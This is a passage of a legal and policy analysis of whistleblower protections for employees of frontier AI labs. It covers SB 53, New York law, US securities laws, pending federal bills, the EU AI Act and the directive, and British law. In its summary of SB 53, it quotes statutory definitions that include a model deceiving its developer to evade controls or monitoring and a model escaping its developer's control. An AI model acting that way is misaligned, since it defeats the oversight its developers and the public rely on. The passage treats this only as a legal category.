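Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies to every industry. An employer may not punish an employee for disclosing information that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a breach of a state or federal law or regulation (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). Employers also may not punish an employee because they think the employee might make such a disclosure, or for refusing to take part in something illegal. If two spouses work at the same lab, the lab may not punish one for the other's report.

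The section does not protect a researcher who tells a manager that a model is too dangerous to release but does not suspect a breach of any law or regulation. It also has an exception that lets an employer enforce the confidentiality of trade secrets. How far that exception reaches is a serious question at an AI lab, where the same file may contain both evidence of a problem and the company's secrets.

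The section generally does not cover freelance contractors. It may cover some workers supplied by an agency, because it defines "employer" to include certain businesses that use them.

An employer that breaks the rule can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000, in addition to other remedies, and the court can order it to pay the employee's legal fees.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large" and have extra duties. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026), LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public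 information, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is now nearly a year old and probably incomplete.

The act added a new chapter to the Labor Code that protects "covered employees". According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident is one of four things:

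- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

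SB 53 almost certainly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it is less clear who else it covers. LawAI notes that its definition could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. It is also unclear whether the law would have covered Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI.

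Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing once a year. An employee who receives the yearly notice can infer that the company considers them covered.

A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the billion. The model must also do one of three things in the incident:

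- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many serious dangers. LawAI points out that a model that helps a criminal carry out a cyberattack falls outside the definition, however large the attack, because a person is directing it. A model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not qualify either. An employee who expects 49 deaths has no protection under this rule.

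The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the danger can come from a model the company has not released. This matters because insiders know the most about unreleased models.

### Broken promises are now breaches of the law

SB 53 also changed what other employees can report under section 1102.5 by creating new legal duties. Large developers must now publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

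Breaking any of these rules violates state law, and any employee in California can report the violation under section 1102.5. An engineer who saw a large lab neglecting its published framework, as in Jacob Hilton's example from 2024, could now report it to the Attorney General, even without being a covered employee. This is probably SB 53's most important contribution to whistleblowing, because employees don't have to argue that they are covered or predict a catastrophe.

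The law's weakness is that each company writes its own framework and can lawfully drop a safety test from it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. An employee who thinks the change is reckless then has to argue that it poses a catastrophic risk.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report these dangers and breaches anonymously within the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, although it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

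For covered employees, these duties fill two of the gaps in OpenAI's published policy, on deadlines and access to the board. But a quarter is a long time if a release is two weeks away. LawAI adds that the act does not forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report, and that this may be easy if only a small group can use the channel.

SB 53 lets an employee use the channel in "good faith", but it bans retaliation only if the employee had "reasonable cause" for the belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

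Outside the company, a covered employee can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from California's public records law. LawAI's objection that the external channels do not guarantee confidentiality is therefore too strong, at least for the hotline, though it is less certain whether a caller's identity stays confidential after the initial review.

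Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and part of the burden of proof moves to the employer. The court can award legal fees and issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues. In deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

A large developer that breaks its own safety framework can owe the state up to $1 million, but LawAI puts the penalty for retaliating against an employee who reported the violation at no more than $10,000. That is at most 0.002% of a large developer's yearly revenue. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, so any deterrent probably comes from damages, court orders and bad publicity.

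### The late amendments

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. They recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An earlier version of SB 53 did cover contractors, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted at the time.

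Amendments on 29 August and 5 September 2025 weakened the bill, days before the final votes. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", in part by removing contractors. Board members and most ordinary employees also lost the special protection. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The office would not say who had requested each edit, and Wiener said he could not recall many of the details.

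Some early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, the whistleblower support group, found the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency and oversight, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough to report.

Rosenberg exaggerates, because the act requires reasonable cause, not proof. But an employee still has to estimate the size of a disaster that has never happened, and could lose their job if a court finds the estimate unreasonable. That could easily deter people from reporting.

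SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Its text doesn't support the Public Press's classification of the act as offering no protection before harm occurs, or its report that employees are protected only after somebody has been hurt, apart from cases of a predicted catastrophe or a breach of the law. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered and which incidents companies must report, not what employees can report. Wiener told the news organisation that he thought protection would apply "before or after" harm, which is correct for catastrophic risks.

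Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the final text. He said that if the bill protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that the labs had legitimate worries about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes "in public or in private". LawAI is generally critical of the limit but sees an advantage in it, because the people who work on these risks are likely to make the best-informed reports.

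The act protects reports only to managers, certain colleagues and government authorities. It does not protect leaks to the press, which weakens Gandhi's argument, and state officials have to consider trade secrets before they pass a report on. It's hard to see what the public gains from excluding contractors. A contractor who tells the Attorney General about a dangerous test result exposes no more than an employee would, and may be the person who ran the test, because labs often hire outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour.

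Wiener also defended SB 53 as the first law he knew of that protects workers who report a safety practice that may be legal. The Public Press replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways had done this for years, as had California's health care law. New York had done it for every industry. SB 53 was a first only for the AI industry and for most workers in California, but that still matters to a safety researcher at a San Francisco lab.

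### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and there is almost no public evidence about how employees have used it. The Attorney General's first annual report on their disclosures is due no earlier than 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymised totals, so it may show how many people came forward but not which companies they worked for. The Office of Emergency Services will begin reporting on safety incidents at the same time. Johnson (2025), a reporter for the Californian news site CalMatters, notes that these reports won't identify the models involved.

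*Trust but Verify*, a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, treats several basic questions about the act as still open, including which companies it should apply to, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Ziosi (2026) and the other contributors call the act "a critical first step" and say that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They know the subject well, but not all of them are outsiders. One has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

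SB 53 might not have protected the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, because its thresholds for harm are high. The law covers warnings to executives, and a cyberattack without human oversight is one of the dangers it lists. But the employees would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The attack itself doesn't seem to have come close to either threshold. They would have had a simpler case if OpenAI's published framework promised monitoring that the company was not carrying out.

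Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar employee who takes the warning to a government body instead, and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect the employee. That conclusion seems right, and it suggests that SB 53 works least well for the failures employees are most likely to see, which are serious but not obviously catastrophic.

### New York

New York Labor Law 740 covers more people and more dangers than SB 53. The law, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who reports something they reasonably believe is against the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". SB 53 uses almost the same phrase, but the New York law doesn't tie it to a definition of catastrophic risk, so the danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people, arise from a single incident or involve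 a weapon.

The law applies to every industry and covers former employees and individual contractors. It lists the public bodies that can receive a report, including courts, police, regulators, and Congress and "any member or employee thereof". An employer that retaliates may have to give the person their job back and pay lost wages and a penalty of up to $10,000. If it acted wilfully or maliciously, it may also have to pay punitive damages.

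California's SB 53 lets a covered employee go straight to the Attorney General, but New York law requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. There are exceptions, for instance when the danger is imminent and serious, when the employee reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence, or when the supervisor already knows and will not act. An employee who loses in New York may also have to pay the employer's legal fees if the court finds that the claim had no basis.

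A warning that AI might escape human control within a decade would probably not be "specific" enough for section 740, but a test result showing that a particular model can help someone make a pathogen might well be.

New York also has a newer law on frontier AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It originally had a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed that section and brought most of the rest of the act close to SB 53, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

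The removal matters less than it seems to, because section 740 still applies. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves existing rights and remedies. It also makes it illegal, from 1 January 2027, for a large developer to fail to follow its own safety framework. Section 740 will protect people who report such a failure, including contractors, whom California leaves out. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, so employees will be able to approach a public body that is meant to understand the subject.

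### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed two laws on financial whistleblowing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 after the financial crisis. Neither mentions AI, but they matter to lab employees because a company that deceives investors about the safety of its models may be committing securities fraud.

Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies that have registered securities with the SEC for public trading or must file regular reports with it, along with their subsidiaries and contractors. It protects employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders, or a breach of SEC rules, to a superior, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, so the act covers them.

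Dodd-Frank also applies to private companies, because the ban on securities fraud covers private sales of shares. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, that the law's protection against retaliation extends only to people who have reported to the SEC. It doesn't protect an employee who complains to a manager, is fired and only then contacts the SEC against that firing.

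Anthropic is between the two positions. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), Bloomberg expected a listing as soon as the autumn, possibly before OpenAI's. As of mid-November, Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have listed its shares either.

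A company comes under Sarbanes-Oxley when its registration takes effect, not when it submits a draft. An Anthropic employee who tells a manager about suspected fraud could therefore have no protection under the act until that date and full protection afterward. In the meantime, section 1102.5 gives staff in California much of the missing protection, because securities fraud violates federal law.

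A stock market listing will also widen what employees can report. A public company has to describe the main risks of its business to investors and keep the description up to date. If it concealed a dangerous test result that investors would have considered important, an employee could report possible fraud without showing that the model threatened anyone, though danger without such concealment would still not be enough.

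### One researcher and seven possible recipients

Suppose a safety researcher at a large lab in San Francisco tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The researcher reasonably believes that this could lead to more than 50 deaths in a single attack. The lab has followed its published framework and told no lies, so nobody is breaking the law. The table shows who the researcher could tell with legal protection, and how that would change if they worked in New York.

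| Recipient | In San Francisco | In New York |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes, under SB 53 | Yes, under section 740 |
| Board | Probably, under SB 53 | Probably, under section 740 |
| State attorney general | Yes, under SB 53 | Yes, under section 740, normally after telling a supervisor |
| SEC | Yes, under SB 53, but not under Dodd-Frank | Yes, under section 740, normally after telling a supervisor |
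| Member of Congress | Unclear under SB 53 | Yes, under section 740, normally after telling a supervisor |
| Nonprofit | No | No |
| Journalist | No | No |

SB 53 probably protects an employee who warns the board. The law covers reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee", and directors have authority over the whole company, but a lawyer could argue that they don't supervise a researcher. The anonymous channel is safer, and the company must pass reports made through it on to the directors anyway.

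SB 53 protects the researcher's report to the SEC because the SEC is a federal authority, even though it would probably have no power to do anything about the model. Dodd-Frank doesn't protect the report, because the researcher suspects no breach of securities law.

The Attorney General is a better choice, though not an ideal one. LawAI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, but it can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thought it unclear which attorney general the act means. The act fairly clearly means California's, because it also requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature.

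Luskin and LawAI both doubt whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", a term SB 53 doesn't define. A court could read the term broadly, because the act requires liberal interpretation, but the researcher would face a risk that a colleague in New York would not.

The answer is the same in both states if the researcher goes to a journalist or a nonprofit. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. Either recipient might get a faster response than any official, but the researcher would have to rely on their discretion instead of the law.

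Every "yes" in the San Francisco column would become a "no" if the researcher were a contractor, were an engineer with no responsibility for safety, or expected 30 deaths instead of 60. But if the lab had lied about the test in its published safety report, section 1102.5 would protect any employee who told a manager, the Attorney General or the SEC.

Sharing documents could also expose the researcher to a trade secret lawsuit. The immunity in federal trade secret law would not apply, because the researcher suspects no breach of the law. SB 53 forbids the lab to enforce a contract that would prevent the disclosure, and unlike section 1102.5 it has no exception for trade secrets. But SB 53 is less certain to stop a lawsuit under federal law, which overrides state law where the two conflict. That uncertainty is a good reason to see a lawyer before sending the test results anywhere.

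### The callers of January 2023

Four of the five laws, all except SB 53, already existed in January 2023, when Harris says people at the labs called him. Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) shows that section 1102.5 was limited to suspected lawbreaking then, as it is now. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* dates the present version of that law to 26 January 2022. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank were much older.

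None of the four laws would have protected a caller for telling Harris or Raskin, because none covers disclosures to a nonprofit. California's law would also not have covered the subject of the calls, since neither an AI race nor a jump in capability was illegal. The financial laws would also have required some suspicion of fraud.

New York's law might have covered the subject of a call if the caller had described a particular danger from a particular model, but the general complaint about a race would probably have been too vague. Harris says the callers wanted him to use his connections in Washington, but an employee in New York could have told a member of Congress directly. That employee would have been legally protected after raising a substantial and specific danger with a supervisor and giving the company a chance to respond. An employee in the same job in California would have been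 protected only if they suspected lawbreaking.

SB 53 would not protect the same call today, since it doesn't cover nonprofits either. It might not even have applied to OpenAI at the time, because outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took far less computing power than the act's threshold.

A call can be legal even if no law protects the caller. A caller who revealed no secret may not have broken any contract, but their employer could probably still have fired them for the call.

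## Bills in Congress and the law in Europe and Britain

In most of the United States, an employee who reports a dangerous but lawful AI model has little protection. A bill in the Senate would protect such employees at private companies across the country. The European Union protects people who report broken rules, but its rules on AI now cover many dangers that are still lawful in America. Since 1999, Britain has protected workers who report a danger to health or safety, even if no one has broken a law.

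### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill, *S. 1792* (U.S. Senate, 2025), went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Unlike California's SB 53, it has no threshold for a company's revenue or computing power and applies to any business that pays a worker. It protects current and former employees and contractors.

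The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would let these people report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire, by theft or other means, an AI system at or beyond the state of the art. An engineer who finds that hundreds of staff can copy a model's weights could report it even if nobody has stolen them, without predicting any deaths or naming a broken law.

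An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part would protect some reports about lawful models, and LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature. The standard comes from the law for government employees, under which courts consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. As in New York, a test result about a particular model is more likely to meet the standard than a forecast about AI in general.

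The words "failure to appropriately respond" make the protection weaker than it looks. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the law for government employees protects a report of the danger itself. They argue that a whistleblower under the bill would also have to show that the company had responded badly, and that the company could cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the whistleblower would only need to reasonably believe that the conduct is a violation.

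The phrase also creates a timing problem. A researcher who discovers a danger and tells a manager the next day is not reporting a failure to respond, because nobody has had a chance to respond yet. Read literally, the bill would protect the researcher's second warning better than the first. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, which would solve both problems.

An employee could report to a supervisor, a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They would not have to tell the company first. Under such a law, Harris's callers could have reported a specific danger to federal officials themselves. But the law would not have protected their calls to him, because the bill doesn't list nonprofits or journalists as recipients.

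An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for reporting.

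The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees 90 days to file a first complaint, because it borrows the procedures of a federal aviation law. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a minimum of three years to file a claim, but the bill sets that limit for court cases. An employee who waited six months could therefore lose the right to complain and, with it, probably the right to sue.

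No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force an employee into private arbitration before they sought relief. The clause doesn't mention confidentiality agreements, but Gitau and colleagues reasonably read it as stopping a company from enforcing one against a protected report. A lab might still argue that an employee broke the law by giving an official trade secrets about a model that was itself lawful. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and the immunity in federal trade secret law covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. Congress could settle the question by extending that immunity to reports of danger.

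### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment had the best chance of reaching a vote because Congress almost always passes the defence bill. The original bill already covered contractors, though they describe this coverage as an improvement made by the amendment.

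Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, took a narrower approach in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of mid-2026. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would forbid AI companies to retaliate against employees or contractors who lawfully report a breach of federal AI law. The remedies resemble those in Grassley's bill, but the draft would not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

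Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a serious defect and argues that the section adds little, because state laws, including California's, already protect employees who report lawbreaking. He is right about employees, but California's general law mostly leaves out contractors, whom the draft would have helped.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would turn leading state whistleblower laws into national standards. But the draft could weaken protection for employees who report dangers that break no law. SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but it would preserve general labour laws. If a court decided that SB 53's whistleblower rules specifically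 regulate AI development, a safety researcher in San Francisco would lose that protection and get nothing comparable.

Opponents of the draft focused on this override, known as preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, says in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Supporters of Grassley's bill had already rejected preemption in a coalition letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published in December. They argued that it would remove the only safety standards for AI. Employees would then have fewer breaches to report, however well the law protected them.

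### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Bullock reported that Trahan's office was willing to consider changing the whistleblower section. On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Scott Peters, one of its Democratic sponsors, described it as the result of work on the earlier draft. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

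*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The comparison covers testing, licensing and liability but not whistleblowing, so it is unclear whether any of the three would protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

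These proposals could still help whistleblowers indirectly. If Congress required models to meet a safety standard, releasing one that failed would break federal law, and employees could report it without arguing about what counts as a substantial danger. Evaluators working in the same building would also be easier to approach than an official in Washington. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so employees in California and New York would keep their current protection.

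| Proposal | Would it protect a report of a lawful danger? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Introduced in both chambers; not law |
| Defence bill amendment | Apparently on the same terms | Offered in June; adoption not confirmed |
| Great American AI Act | No | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
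| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Original in committee; Trahan has published a revision |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Recently introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Unclear | Discussion draft in the House |

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed Grassley's bill and its House companion, which Obernolte sponsors, as "Introduced" in June, and neither chamber appears to have passed the bill since. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

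### What Grassley's bill would leave out

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think it would help too late, because it deals with confidentiality agreements only after someone has spoken. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers lets the agency punish a company for the agreement itself. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

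They want a similar rule for AI. A ban on such contracts would be a sensible addition, but Congress would also have to assign an agency to look for them. The SEC has investigators who do this, and Grassley's bill gives no agency that job.

The bill also leaves out people whom the lab doesn't pay. Gitau and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an independent evaluation organisation who sees that a lab has reported only its favourable test results. If the lab gives the organisation access to a model but no money, the researcher is neither an employee nor a contractor of the lab. They propose covering anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

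Extending coverage to outside testers would also require a different remedy, because double back pay would not help someone who never had a salary from the lab. A tester's main loss would be access to the model, so the law would need to let a court restore it. The court would also have to distinguish retaliation from a lab's legitimate decision to cut off a tester who had broken its security rules.

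The third concern is that the bill doesn't say whether lost equity counts as back pay. Kokotajlo risked losing his equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. According to Gitau and colleagues, a typical engineer at Anthropic reports total pay of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity and the engineer spends a year out of work, double back pay would be about $557,000 for salary alone, or about $1.1 million with equity included.

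The smaller sum would replace that year's total pay, so the doubling partly makes up for leaving equity out. It wouldn't replace shares from earlier years that the engineer had lost or could not sell. A court might award those as damages, but Gitau and colleagues say the case law is limited and contested. An employee with most of their savings in a lab's shares would be risking those savings on how a judge read the bill. Congress could remove that risk by mentioning equity explicitly.

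Many lab employees also depend on their employer for a visa. If they lose their job, they may have to leave the country long before a court reinstates them. Gitau and colleagues propose letting employees who make a credible case of retaliation stay and work in the United States for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. This might be the most valuable change for foreign researchers, but it would add immigration, a much more contentious subject, to a bill that has support from both parties.

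### Objections to the bill

Few people have openly opposed Grassley's bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists organisations that backed it in June 2025, including Harris and Raskin's Center for Humane Technology. They argued that insiders had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

Companies are likely to object that employees would give away trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that this is a real trade-off but argues that the bill protects employers' legitimate interests and is better than SB 53. The bill's limits on who can receive a report support that view, except that an employee could report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whom the Constitution protects from lawsuits over what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that immunity to read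 from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. Companies might reasonably ask for a secure procedure for sensitive technical material.

They could also object to the bill's breadth, since its definition of AI covers far more than frontier models and its rules would apply to small firms as well as to OpenAI. But most complaints about ordinary software would not involve a substantial and specific danger. A threshold based on computing power would exclude weak models, but it would also exclude some dangerous ones.

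Other critics worry that people expect too much of whistleblowers. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* accepts that they are essential to the safety system but argues that they shouldn't be left to do a regulator's job. The bill's text supports this criticism, because it doesn't require anyone who receives a report to investigate it and gives recipients no power over a lawful model.

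Whistleblower protection is also not the first priority for many groups that want stricter AI laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for binding safety standards, independent audits and no weakening of state laws. They said whistleblower protection deserved attention but left it out of their minimum demands, although auditors would learn much more if employees could speak to them safely.

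### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards for member states' laws. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety, public health and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that act since 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive protected an employee who reported a concern about AI only if the concern fell within one of the existing fields.

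The directive covers more people than Grassley's bill. Besides employees and contractors, it protects shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects colleagues who help a whistleblower. To qualify for protection, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers.

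The directive does not cover a danger that the EU's rules do not address. It defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of those rules. The second part of the definition could cover a company that follows the wording of a rule while evading its aim.

More AI dangers are illegal in the EU than in the United States. The AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. If a lab sold a model there that could help make a biological weapon and did little to reduce the risk, it could be breaking the Act. An employee in Dublin could report that as a breach, but a colleague in Texas with the same concern might be unable to cite any law the lab had broken.

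EU law may help employees least when their warnings concern unreleased models, because the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The directive protects reports of breaches that are "very likely to occur", so an employee could try to show that the lab was about to release a non-compliant model in Europe. If the lab has no plan to release the model there, there may be no breach to report.

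Member states may go further than the directive, and some have. French law protects people who report a threat to the public interest, and Irish law covers a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. An employee in either country may be able to report a model that complies with the AI Act. This matters particularly in Ireland, because several American AI companies have offices in Dublin.

The directive encourages employees to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach and they don't fear retaliation, but they can go straight to an authority. The company or authority must acknowledge the report within seven days, with some exceptions for authorities, and give feedback within three months. An authority can take six months in justified cases.

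An employee can then go public if nobody has taken appropriate action in time. They can do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible; or
- reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

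The directive's introduction lists passing information to the media or to civil society organisations as examples of public disclosure. A call to a nonprofit such as the Center for Humane Technology would therefore probably have to meet these conditions, even if the caller spoke in confidence. Grassley's bill does not protect going public. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add that protection under similar conditions, and they acknowledge that this would be new in American law.

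The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also has the expertise to understand such reports, and it opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions and updates through an encrypted system. People who report to EU bodies get the same protection as those who report to national authorities. The Right to Warn letter called for an anonymous way to report to a specialist regulator, and the tool comes closer to that than SB 53's hotline does. Koch and Ganz advised on the tool, according to Gitau and colleagues.

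From the tool's opening until August 2026, people could use it to report breaches of the AI Act, but Article 87 did not yet protect them. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report about a model on sale in Europe, but may still have no claim under European employment law if the lab dismisses them in California.

European law is clearer about secrets than Grassley's bill is. A company cannot hold an employee liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if the employee had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach and met the directive's other conditions. As in the American bill, no contract can waive this protection.

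### Britain

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 lists the subjects that a worker may report:

- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

Parliament added sexual harassment to the list in the Employment Rights Act 2025. The fourth item, which covers danger to a person, matters most for AI because it applies even if nobody has broken a law. It requires no minimum number of deaths, and the person in danger can be in another country. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so this law applies to many people who work on frontier models.

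The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show the danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger can be past, present or "likely". An employment tribunal has interpreted "likely" in another part of the list as more probable than not. That test may be easier to meet here, because the worker has to show that people are likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to be hurt. A model that gives a few criminals useful help with a weapon might endanger people even if an attack remains improbable.

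A general fear would be harder to protect under the act, because British courts require a disclosure to contain enough specific facts to show the problem. A worker who says "this model passed our test for weapons assistance" is much safer than one who says "the race is out of control". The act protects employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not people who are genuinely self-employed or unpaid.

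A weakness of British law is that AI lab employees have no obvious regulator to tell. The government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", the outside bodies that can receive reports on particular subjects, but no body appears to be listed for AI as such. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has the expertise to understand a report, but it is not a regulator and doesn't appear to be on the list either.

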